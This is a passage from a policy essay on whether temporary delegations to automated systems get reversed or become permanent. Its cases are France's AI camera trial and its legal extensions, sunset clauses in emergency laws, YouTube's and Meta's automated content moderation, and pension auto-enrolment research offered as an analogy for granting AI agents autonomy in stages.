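|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 74% |
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Overcrowding | SNCF, six events | 28 | 100% |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 33% |
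| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |

These percentages don't show how many events the software missed. Counting those would have required someone to watch all the footage. Users also set some thresholds high to avoid getting too many alerts, which reduces false alarms but probably makes the software miss more real events. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics.

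Abandoned objects were the transport operators' great hope, because each suspect bag can close part of a station. At SNCF during the Olympics, 168 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects were wrong, and 81 of the 102 correct ones showed cleaning equipment. That left 21 that SNCF considered relevant. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage. (Dumont and de La Gontrie put SNCF's share of correct alerts for objects at 23%, which doesn't fit the committee's counts.)

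The software was worse at detecting fires and falls. It mistook illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a fallen person. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that every fall alert was false. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May, the software raised false alarms when people scratched their noses. By the Christmas market, it could spot soldiers' rifles, and it also detected a blunt katana won at the funfair.

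The film festival also showed how this kind of delegation can fail. The software was meant to direct operators' attention, but it raised 37,194 alarms, more than they could check. They checked 25,639, and none required anyone to go and look. Later events in Cannes went better, after the city chose more suitable cameras and raised the alarm thresholds.

The alerts led to very few interventions across the whole trial. The Paris police made one, against an intruder near the Olympic site at Vaires-sur-Marne, and SNCF made seven. RATP staff referred 62 cases to the control room, and a few of these led to action. The committee considered the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved, though it described the software's operational value as "limited but real", since an alert can prompt a useful check even when nobody needs to intervene. RATP also halved its response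 time once an alert came in.

The software was least useful at the Olympics, the event Parliament had given as the reason for the trial. So many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were present that they would have noticed most problems anyway. The Paris police were also reluctant to change their methods for the most important event in years. The software helped more at places like Vaires-sur-Marne, where the area was too large to patrol but officers could arrive quickly.

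### Too thin to keep, too thin to stop

The committee declined to recommend ending the trial, extending it or making it permanent. Its task, set by decree, was to assess the software's technical performance, its operational effects and its impact on security and civil liberties, and it considered the choice between these options political. It also thought its evidence too narrow for a general verdict on AI in video surveillance, because the trial had covered only two products, a few kinds of event and one exceptional summer. This restraint was reasonable, because even better data on how many intrusions the software finds could not show whether finding them justifies the automated analysis of everyone in a station.

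In February 2025, Dumont and de La Gontrie recommended continuing the trial. They argued that its results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

The argument shifts the burden of proof. Under the 2023 law, the authority would lapse unless Parliament found a reason to continue it, so a lack of evidence counted against the software. Dumont and de La Gontrie kept that standard for permanence, which they said should depend on proof that the system works and doesn't harm civil liberties, but they treated the lack of evidence as a reason for an extension. If every inconclusive evaluation leads to another term, weak evaluations raise the chance of renewal in the expected-life formula, and bodies that want to keep a system have little to gain from evaluating it well.

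A good defence of their position is that the trial's own rules explain much of the weakness of its results. Most events lasted two or three days, too short to adjust the settings properly, and an interior ministry official had to be present during the adjustments. Each user could try only one product. Ending the trial at that point would have meant rejecting the software largely because of how Parliament and the ministry had organised the test.

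Extending a trial like this makes sense if the next round can answer questions the first could not, and if someone has said in advance what result would end the trial. Dumont and de La Gontrie addressed the first condition by proposing a choice of products, longer deployments and an evaluation committee with legally guaranteed independence. But none of their five proposals included a result that would end the trial. Longer deployments also meant using the software where no event was taking place, so their remedy for thin evidence was to allow wider use of the software.

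The evidence was also thinner for some of the eight uses than for others. It gave some reason to continue using the software to detect intrusions, but the results for fires and falls were already bad enough to justify stopping. The government can remove a use without a new law because the list is in a decree.

### A lapse, a revival and an extension

The users decided early that they wanted to keep the system. On 25 September 2024, four months before the committee reported, the head of the Paris police told members of the National Assembly that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it. All four users later asked Parliament to make the system permanent or at least extend the trial.

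Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a transport security bill. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the cameras, the Constitutional Council struck out the amendment on 24 April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill. The objection was procedural, and the Council had upheld the trial itself in 2023.

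The trial had already lapsed by the time of that decision, and it stayed lapsed for at least ten months. Users could rely on ordinary camera surveillance, which they had never given up. The expiry clause ended the trial, but Parliament would have renewed it almost at once if a rule about amendments had not prevented it.

On 27 January 2026 a joint committee of both houses agreed on the text of a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Article 35 revived the trial until the end of 2027, more than two years before those Games begin. It also opened the trial to more local staff and required ethics training. One rapporteur described the article as a prolongation, while another, Jean-Michel Arnaud, called it a "pérennisation", which means making something permanent (Proença, Sorre and colleagues, 2026, *Rapport*).

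Less than four months later, on 20 May 2026, the Senate was debating a further extension. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists it as Article 19 of a bill on public order. The revived trial could hardly have produced much new evidence by then. Parliament passed the bill, known as RIPOST, and in the summer the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the changes in Article 50 of the final law. The trial now runs until 2030 and covers buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The prefect, the state's local representative, can authorise the software for up to three months at a time instead of one, and renew it as long as the threat lasts.

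The word "permanently" matters more than the longer period. In 2023 the Constitutional Council required prefects to end an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer held. That works as a step-down rule for a concert, which ends the same evening. It has much less effect at a railway station permanently exposed to terrorism, because that exposure may never end.

La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each law makes the technology more familiar and avoids a real debate about whether to have it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already warned similarly in 2019 that facial recognition experiments should not have the aim or effect of getting people used to intrusive surveillance. In 2020 it added that uncontrolled use of "smart" cameras could make them seem ordinary. Habituation is hard to test, though. A survey for the evaluation committee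 found the public broadly in favour, with some worries about safeguards, but this could be because the safeguards reassured people or because they had got used to the cameras.

Supporters can point out that users largely kept to the rules. The CNIL carried out nine inspections and told senators that the uses it saw were within the law. The evaluation committee found one procedural breach, in which the Paris police published an authorisation five days late. The 2023 law also restricted earlier practice. Several cities had already bought such software on an uncertain legal basis, and SNCF and RATP cancelled tests planned for 2024 in a European project because the new law did not allow them.

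The police kept to the law's limits even when they were inconvenient. During the Olympics, fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights in a row. The Paris police considered using the software to find the cause, but the case did not strictly fall within the law and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers went through the footage themselves and found that a marten was responsible. The police described the case to the committee to show why they needed more freedom to use the software, although it also shows that they could manage without it.

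The good compliance record answers the charge that users would abuse the system, but the critics' main complaint is that Parliament moved the limits, which it did lawfully. The evaluation found that the software added little at events, and Parliament responded by allowing it elsewhere. That may be a sensible correction of a badly designed trial, but it is also what a one-way expansion of powers would look like. The Olympic justification is hard to take at face value because the 2027 end date leaves a two-year gap before the 2030 Games. The expansion has been in legal authority, and the 2024 trial's 800 cameras were few compared with SNCF's 70,000.

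Some attempts to widen the practice have not succeeded. An Assemblée nationale amendment to a separate bill on shops used the Olympic trial's safeguards as a model. La Quadrature du Net reports that this bill has stalled and that the joint committee on RIPOST removed a similar provision.

### Expiry dates in emergency law

Emergency laws give a longer record of what happens when an expiry date arrives, and the outcome depends heavily on who can renew the power. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president, acting alone, renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, to freeze Iranian assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president renewed the emergency, and it was still in force 45 years after Carter declared it.

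Congress can end such an emergency early, but since 1985 it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it in 2021. The annual limit on these emergencies does little because the president, who holds the powers, also decides whether to renew them.

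Congress had to pass a new law to renew the temporary powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. It had passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two. One let investigators keep tapping a suspect who changed phones, and the other let them demand records from businesses. The National Security Agency used the power to demand business records to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

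Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. When the two powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, they lapsed briefly, and Congress restored them only after ending the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 because politicians could not agree on terms, and Congress had not revived them five years later. The expiry dates did not end most of the powers, but they gave critics a bargaining position they would not have had against a permanent law.

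The UK Coronavirus Act 2020 came closer to what people expect of a temporary law. Most of its emergency powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Members could only accept or reject the whole package, and they accepted it each time, including by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020. Ministers dropped many of the powers early, and most of the rest lapsed in March 2022. A few lasted longer, including the rules on remote court hearings, which the government extended by six months. Parliament wrote a version of those rules into permanent law.

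The act is weaker evidence for expiry clauses than it seems. England's lockdown rules rested mainly on a 1984 public health law with no end date, so ministers could let the emergency act expire and still impose lockdowns. The pandemic had also visibly eased by March 2022, whereas the threat of terrorism never ends on a particular day.

A French precedent is closer to the camera trial. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which Parliament extended six times. The state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law put milder versions of its main powers, including house searches and restrictions on people's movements, into ordinary law. Those powers were supposed to be a trial until the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

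Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a sunset clause lets lawmakers act under uncertainty and decide again once they know more. In practice the second decision is often perfunctory. Kearney (1990) surveyed American states that had put expiry dates on government agencies and found that about a third of the states had repealed or suspended the scheme. The reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012) were similarly critical of sunset clauses in Australian counter-terrorism law. One of the powers they studied let the security service detain people for questioning. The Australian Parliament created it in 2003 with a three-year limit and kept extending it until 2020, although the service never used it. Higgs had described unused authority surviving in the same way in the United States.

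None of this shows how long the same powers would have lasted without an expiry date. Lawmakers tend to attach expiry dates to the powers that worry them most, which may be the ones governments most want to keep. An expiry date can also help a power pass. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, the French government's legal adviser, reviewed the camera bill and found no constitutional objection to an experiment limited in time and space. Parliament had loosened both limits by 2026.

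## Content moderation in 2020: emergency automation and the return of human reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube let software remove videos that no person had reviewed. It called the measure temporary but set no end date. Within six months it began bringing reviewers back, after the software had removed too many harmless videos. By contrast, the French camera trial had an expiry clause, and Parliament extended it twice.

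### Who decides in an ordinary month

Large platforms receive far more posts than people can check, so software screens them first. On YouTube, it scans each video as soon as someone tries to publish it. The software compares the upload with digital fingerprints of videos that reviewers have already rejected, and a machine-learning model estimates whether new videos break the rules.

YouTube lets software remove spam and re-uploads of rejected videos without human review. Other videos that the software flags generally go to a trained reviewer, unless the company has "a high degree of certainty" that they break the rules. Reviewers also check videos that users report.

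According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), human reviewers find every quarter that millions of machine-flagged videos don't violate its policies. Their decisions also help train the software.

With fewer staff in some offices, YouTube announced on 16 March 2020 that software would start removing some content without human review. It had roughly 10,000 reviewers, many of them at partner companies, and far fewer could now work. YouTube could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave some harmful videos up, or it could let software remove videos that might break its rules. It chose to remove too much rather than too little. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

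YouTube also limited the damage a mistake could do. Normally a channel that breaks the rules gets a warning and then strikes. The first strike stops it from posting for a week, and three within 90 days end the channel. During the emergency, YouTube withheld strikes for unreviewed removals unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules, so a mistaken removal by the software would seldom lead to the loss of a channel. Consistent with this, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that YouTube closed about 2 million channels in each of the first two quarters of 2020, even though video removals nearly doubled.

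### What appeals reveal about mistakes

YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, which human reviewers decided. The table shows the last quarter before the change took full effect and the first full quarter after it.

| YouTube videos, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
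| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(YouTube described the new total as more than double the old one, but it was 1.87 times as high.)

Neither percentage measures the software's error rate. The 50% covers only removals that were appealed, and someone who posted a harmless video is more likely to appeal than someone who posted an obviously violent one. The 1.4% counts every unappealed removal as correct, but many uploaders never appeal, especially if few people had seen the video.

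If the people deciding appeals get them right, the true error rate is the share of removed videos that were reinstated divided by the share of mistaken removals that uploaders appealed. If uploaders appealed half of the mistaken removals, 2.8% of the removals in the second quarter were mistakes, or about 320,000 videos. If they appealed only a tenth, the error rate was 14%, or 1.6 million videos. It would reach 50% only if uploaders were no more likely to appeal a mistaken removal than a correct one.

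YouTube's remark about reviewers clearing millions of flagged videos suggests that the number of mistakes was well above 161,000. If the software had removed even a tenth of two million such videos, it would have made at least 200,000 mistakes.

It is easier to establish that mistakes increased than to count them. Reinstatements almost quadrupled while removals less than doubled, so the share of removals that YouTube reversed roughly doubled. The increase in mistakes was probably larger than these figures suggest, because YouTube was withholding strikes and creators had less reason to appeal when they could lose only one video. Some of the appeals and reinstatements concern videos removed in the previous quarter, which makes the comparison less exact.

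### Reviewers return to YouTube

In September 2020 the Financial Times reported that YouTube was going back to using more human moderators. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the report's opening, which said YouTube had given machines "greater autonomy" that spring. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that reducing human oversight had led to a jump in removals, and that a significant proportion of the removed videos broke no rules.

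Mohan's explanation, also reported by Tubefilter, was that machines could not be as precise as people and that YouTube had chosen to err on the side of protecting users. He said software still made most removals, but reviewers were better at nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube was therefore sending cases where context mattered back to human reviewers.

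YouTube saw that the software was making more mistakes and reduced its autonomy. Under a ratchet, the software would have kept that autonomy despite the evidence. Going back was fairly easy because the reviewers were at home and still had their training and, for the most part, their jobs. The original reason for the measure was also weakening, as some reviewers could work again. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the return was due to the mistakes and how much to the reviewers' availability.

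The return of human reviewers was also incomplete. On 23 April 2021, YouTube (2021) announced that it would "continue to rely more on technology" because infections were rising in some parts of the world. By then, the temporary measure had lasted 13 months in some form.

### Fewer appeals at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook (now Meta), which also owned Instagram, sent all its content reviewers home in March 2020. It too relied more on software, but the effects differed by type of content. Facebook acted on 9.6 million hate speech posts in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second. On Instagram, action against suicide and self-injury content fell by 79%. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company depended heavily on people to review suicide and child-exploitation content. Reviewers could not do that work at home, where family members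 might see the screen.

The two categories also developed differently when reviewers began to return. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) covers the third quarter, when the company still had fewer reviewers than usual. Action on suicide and self-injury content on Instagram, which needed reviewers, rose from 277,400 posts back to 1.3 million, about the level before the pandemic. Action on hate speech on Facebook stayed at 22.1 million, and the newly automated work in that category remained automated.

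Facebook had planned some of this automation before the pandemic. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, says in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that the company "expedited some work which was already underway". It was building a system in which AI ranks content by severity for reviewers, while software takes the first action on more of the remaining content. Rosen doesn't say Facebook would undo this when its offices reopened.

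Outsiders also had less evidence of mistakes at Facebook than at YouTube, because Facebook couldn't always offer appeals. Users could say that they disagreed with a decision, but employees looked for patterns across these responses, so a person whose photograph was wrongly removed might never hear back.

EFF, the American digital-rights group, examined the results. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million images as child nudity or sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second, it removed about half a million and restored ten, compared with the roughly 8,000 it would have restored at the first quarter's rate. Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter, so the drop in reinstatements was not evidence that the software had become more accurate.

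EFF's own figures don't support its further argument that users got more posts back on Facebook because they could appeal there. Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed as terrorist content, about 6%, and none of those restorations followed an appeal, so the company evidently found many mistakes itself. But without appeals, users depend on the company to look for mistakes, and nobody outside can tell how hard it looked.

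### Did YouTube's automation recede?

The most quoted statistic is the share of removed videos that software flagged first. It was 81% in late 2017 and 88% by spring 2018, according to early figures that YouTube has since revised. It was about 95% in the second quarter of 2020, during the emergency, based on the counts in TechRadar's *YouTube uses artificial intelligence to remove 11 million videos in a quarter*. Two years later it was 93%, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. In early 2025, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* page showed a quarterly share of 96.5%.

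YouTube's automated share of removals counts every removed video that software flagged first, including those a reviewer then decided to remove. The share could stay at 95% whether people checked every flag or none, so it can't show whether YouTube restored human review or let the emergency automation become permanent.

Other figures suggest that YouTube withdrew its instruction to remove too much. Removals fell to 4.4 million in the second quarter of 2022, below the pre-pandemic level. They later rose, but without the earlier surge in successful appeals. In early 2025, Google's *Appeals* page showed 9.1 million removals, 369,000 appeals and 46,000 reinstatements. Reinstatements were 13% of appeals and 0.5% of removals, both lower than in early 2020. Better software, more human review or stricter appeal reviewers would each produce this pattern, so the figures show only that the signs of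 over-removal had gone.

YouTube's written procedure in 2026 also resembles the one from before the pandemic. Most machine flags go to a person, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles any appeal. But the procedure makes an exception for cases of high certainty, which will become more common as YouTube's models improve. People could then decide far fewer cases without any change to the procedure's wording.

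### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta has openly announced such a change. It first moved the other way in January 2025, when it began relaxing its enforcement to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) credits a "more targeted deployment of automated systems" with reducing mistakes. In the same report, published in December 2025, Meta announced that it would move to large language models over the next few years and reduce human review in areas the models could handle.

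In March 2026, Meta (2026) added that it would rely less on outside companies for this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

The change has gone faster than "the next few years" implied. By June, Meta was saying that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline overstates the plan. The 90% refers to the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, not 90% of the staff, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). Both articles followed a Financial Times report based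 on four people familiar with the plans. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, says the switch could save Meta billions of dollars a year and is part of a wider effort to cut operating costs.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a model will take over only after it has consistently beaten the existing systems in every test, a condition YouTube could not set in the spring of 2020. Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but the model only has to do better than current methods. In one test, models found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which results to publish and mentions no area where the models fell short.

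Meta also publishes its "enforcement precision", the percentage of all removals that were correct, which gives a better estimate of the true error rate than appeals can. In the third quarter of 2025 it was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts both at around 91 to 92% by the middle of 2026. Mistaken removals therefore did not become more common as language models took over much of the reviewing, which is evidence in Meta's favour. But the figure covers all removals, including those that software was already making, so it could hide a decline in precision in the cases that people used to decide.

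Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that stay up. Meta tracks those through prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules. Prevalence remained steady in most areas, but the estimate depends on who labels the sample. Meta has attributed past increases in prevalence to changes in how it trains its reviewers, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI will help with the measurement. If the models that check the sample make the same mistakes as the models that remove posts, they will not detect the harmful posts that the removal models missed.

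### The pandemic's share in later automation

YouTube partly reversed its emergency automation. It gave up a setting that removed too many videos and brought back human reviewers for the decisions that its software handled badly. It never promised to keep the 2019 division of work between reviewers and software, and the software kept improving. YouTube's later automation was a decision about different software, so the return of reviewers still counts as a reversal rather than a pause.

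The pandemic had a more lasting effect at Facebook, where it sped up a reorganisation, but most of the growth in automated detection came earlier. Software found 24% of the hate speech that Facebook acted on when the company first published the figure, and 89% in the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly over before reviewers went home. The figure rose to 95% in the emergency quarter. Meta's current language models did not exist in 2020, and the company narrowed its automated enforcement in 2025 before expanding it again. Better models and the prospect of large savings explain the timing of the 2026 change much better than habits left over from the pandemic.

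Reversing automation may be harder next time. In 2020 both companies could restore capacity by calling back reviewers who already knew the rules. If Meta's contractors move on to other work, the company would have to recruit and train replacements. Meta plans to strengthen its own team of specialists, who could discover that a model was failing but could hardly take over half of the company's reviews while engineers repaired it.

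## Workplace pensions: automatic enrolment and automatic increases

Nobody can observe how YouTube would have moderated videos without the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much of its later automation the emergency caused. Workplace pensions allow a cleaner comparison. Many employers began enrolling new staff automatically on a set date, while staff hired a few months earlier still had to sign up. Economists have followed both groups, in some cases for five years.

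Much of this research concerns the American 401(k) plan, a retirement account that an employer runs for its staff. The employee chooses what percentage of pay to contribute and which funds to hold. Many employers add a match, which is a contribution in proportion to the employee's own. Plans used to be opt-in, so an employee who never returned the form saved nothing. Under automatic enrolment the plan is opt-out. The employer picks the initial contribution rate and fund, and deductions continue until the employee changes or stops them. This is a modest form of delegation, since the payroll system carries out a savings decision that the employee used to make.

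### The default set the terms too

On 1 April 1998, an American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared employees hired in the twelve months after the change with those hired in the twelve months before. When each group had worked there for three to fifteen months, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining the plan on the same day, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference by itself.

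The company had set the default contribution at 3% of pay, all invested in a money market fund, which is low-risk and behaves much like a savings account. Of the new recruits, 61% kept both defaults, a combination only about 1% of earlier recruits had chosen. Members who had signed up on their own contributed 7.4% of pay on average, compared with 4.4% for those enrolled automatically. Earlier recruits put roughly 70% of their contributions into shares, while new recruits put in 16%.

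Some of this difference arose because the default brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated how much. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 48.5 percentage points. If all of those extra members had stayed at 3%, alongside the 4.4% of staff who would have picked 3% anyway, 52.9% of new recruits would have been contributing at that rate, but 65.1% were. The difference, about 12% of staff, represents people who would probably have joined without the default but at another rate, usually a higher one. They make up about a third of those who would have joined by themselves.

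Participation more than doubled, but average saving per employee, counting non-members as saving nothing, rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. The default determined how much people saved and where the money went, as well as whether they joined. The same could easily happen with a grant of autonomy. A team that lets an agent start in automatic mode also accepts whatever that mode permits, and people who would have set a narrower scope if they had chosen the settings themselves may never look at them.

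Automatic enrolment had the most influence on the people least likely to join by themselves. In the pay group with the lowest participation, 13% were members under the old system and 80% under the new one. In the group with the highest, participation went from 68% to 95%. Lower-paid staff also kept the default rate and fund more often, so whoever set those terms was mainly setting them for people who had given the matter little thought or had little spare time for it.

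### Agreeing today to later steps

One remedy for a low default is to raise it in steps, which is the closest human counterpart to giving an AI system more autonomy in stages. Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save More Tomorrow (TM)*, tested a voluntary version at a mid-sized manufacturing company. A financial consultant first advised employees to save more immediately, then offered those who said they couldn't afford it a different plan. The plan would raise their contribution by three percentage points at each pay rise until it reached a limit or they left the plan. Of those offered the plan, 78% accepted.

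The table shows average contributions, as a percentage of pay, over the next 40 months.

| Group | Before | First pay rise | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the advice at once | 4.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Agreed to later steps | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 13.6 |

The people who had refused a single large increase ended up saving far more than those who had accepted it. Thaler and Benartzi did not assign people to groups at random, but enthusiasm for saving can hardly explain the result, since the group that ended up saving more was the more reluctant one at the start. About 98% of participants were still in the plan after the second pay rise and 80% after the fourth. Most of those who dropped out stopped further increases but kept the higher rate they had already reached.

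Several things make such steps hard to refuse. When people sign up, the increases lie in the future and cost nothing yet. Each one then comes with a pay rise, so take-home pay never falls and nobody feels a loss. After that, inertia keeps people in until they reach the limit or opt out, as Benartzi and Thaler (2013) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*. A company might similarly agree in advance to widen an agent's permissions with every new model. Each extension would come with a visible improvement, as each pension increase comes with a pay rise, and anyone who wanted to stop would have to argue against a decision that colleagues had already made.

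Employers later made automatic increases a default too. An influential early study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported that about 25% of employees took the increases when they had to ask for them, and about 85% did when they had to opt out to avoid them. In 2013 Benartzi and Thaler put the extra saving across the United States at $7.4 billion a year, assuming that everyone who accepted the increases saved an additional 3% of pay because of them.

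### From the first year to the fifth

Those figures greatly overstated the lasting effects. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Earlier studies had mostly looked at employees who stayed with the firm, but Choi and colleagues also accounted for what happened when people left.

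Leaving a job can reduce an employee's retirement savings. Many firms let employees keep the employer's matching contributions only after several years of service, a rule called vesting, and people who change jobs often take their savings as cash. Suppose someone contributes 3% of pay and the employer matches it, for a total of 6%. If they leave before the match vests, only their own 3% remains. If they then cash out 42% of the account, the average in the study, less than 2% of pay is left in savings.

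Choi and colleagues compared people who stayed for different lengths of time by calculating the constant contribution rate that would have given each employee the savings they actually had when the job ended. The table shows how much the policies raised that rate, in percentage points of pay, as the calculation became more complete.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment | Automatic increases | Both together |
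|---|---|---|---|
| First year, assuming 85% accept the increases | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year, with the increases people really took | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Five years of contributions | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Less matching money that leavers forfeited | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Less withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Across all nine firms, the average effect fell from 2.6 to 0.6 points. The smaller effect is still real, and after allowing for withdrawals, automatic enrolment reduced the share of employees with no lasting savings from the job by 12 percentage points. But a study that stopped after a year and assumed that people accepted their automatic increases would have overstated the gain about fourfold.

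Part of the decline in the estimate for automatic enrolment, the fall from 2.20 to 1.84, occurred mainly because employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up. This had also begun at the company Madrian and Shea studied, where participation among employees hired before automatic enrolment rose from 37% to 49% in a year. When the gap closes this way, the effect of the default shrinks while participation keeps growing. The effect could disappear even if nobody ever opted out.

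The rest of the decline, from 1.84 to 0.62, came from people leaving their jobs, which ended the arrangement. In plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, 29% of new employees had left within a year and 52% within three. If a departing employee's account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking and post a cheque, and nearly all the money in such accounts left the pension system. Employees who moved to a new job also started again at the lowest rate on the schedule. Job changes therefore had some of the effect of an expiry clause, though nobody had designed them to.

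Many people also declined automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees took the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These averages slightly overstate refusal because they include employees who already contributed as much as the schedule would ever require. Without them, the figures were 54%, 48% and 39%. The share taking the first increase ranged from 14% at one firm to 87% at another, and Vanguard's records show that about 60% accepted each time. Using Vanguard's acceptance rates, Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic increases would add 0.87 points instead of 0.23.

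None of these figures comes close to 85%, and the way Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler collected their data probably explains much of the gap. At all but one of their firms, the records ended before the first increase was due, so they could count only the people who hadn't yet refused. Designers of a staged grant of autonomy could be misled in the same way if they took silence at the planning meeting as agreement to every later stage.

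Colleagues without automatic increases raised their own contributions at a similar pace, which suggests that most employees who accepted the increases would have raised their contributions anyway.

Most people in Save More Tomorrow, who had agreed to the increases themselves, were still taking them at the fourth, whereas most people whose employer had put them on a schedule were not taking the third. This difference may have other causes, since the studies cover different firms and periods, and the staff in Save More Tomorrow had also talked to an adviser. If it does come from having agreed, an explicit commitment to expand an AI system's autonomy may be harder to stop than a default that nobody agreed to.

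### A form that everyone had to return

An employer can also set no default and require an answer. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues describe a large American financial services company that did this without quite meaning to. Until November 1997, it gave new full-time staff 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. There was no real penalty for ignoring the form, and the company left anyone who did out of the plan. But the form came in a packet with legally required ones, the personnel department chased people who forgot, and about 95% returned it.

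The company then replaced the paper form with a telephone line that employees could call at any time to enrol. It wanted a more convenient system and didn't expect the change to affect saving. Three months after being hired, 69% of employees given the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those given only the telephone number. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, since on average they chose about the same contribution rate in their first weeks as later recruits had reached after two and a half years. However, Carroll and colleagues can't separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of using paper. The company also made the plan more attractive when it introduced the telephone line, though this should have narrowed the gap.

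The effect of active choice on participation lasted no longer than that of automatic enrolment. The gap narrowed from 28 points to 17 after two years and to 5 after three and a half, again because the slower group caught up. In terms of the two-state model, people who had only the telephone number joined at roughly 2% a month, and hardly anyone in either group left the plan. The form required an earlier decision, but only once, so it gave members no later occasion to reconsider.

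Carroll and colleagues also modelled mathematically when each arrangement is best. Active choice does well when people put decisions off and when the right answer differs a lot from one person to another. A default does better when people know less about their own interests than whoever sets it. By that reasoning, a coding agent's approval settings are a good candidate for active choice, because a toy project and a payment system need different settings and the team usually knows which it has. The company lost its compulsory question when it moved enrolment from paper to the telephone only for convenience, which shows how easily such a safeguard can disappear.

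### Britain asks again, in one direction

British law requires employers to enrol eligible staff in a pension, and an employee who opts out within a month gets their contributions back. About every three years, the employer must re-enrol most eligible staff who have left the scheme, and anyone who still doesn't want to save has to opt out again. There is no matching rule that stops everyone's contributions every three years unless they choose to continue.

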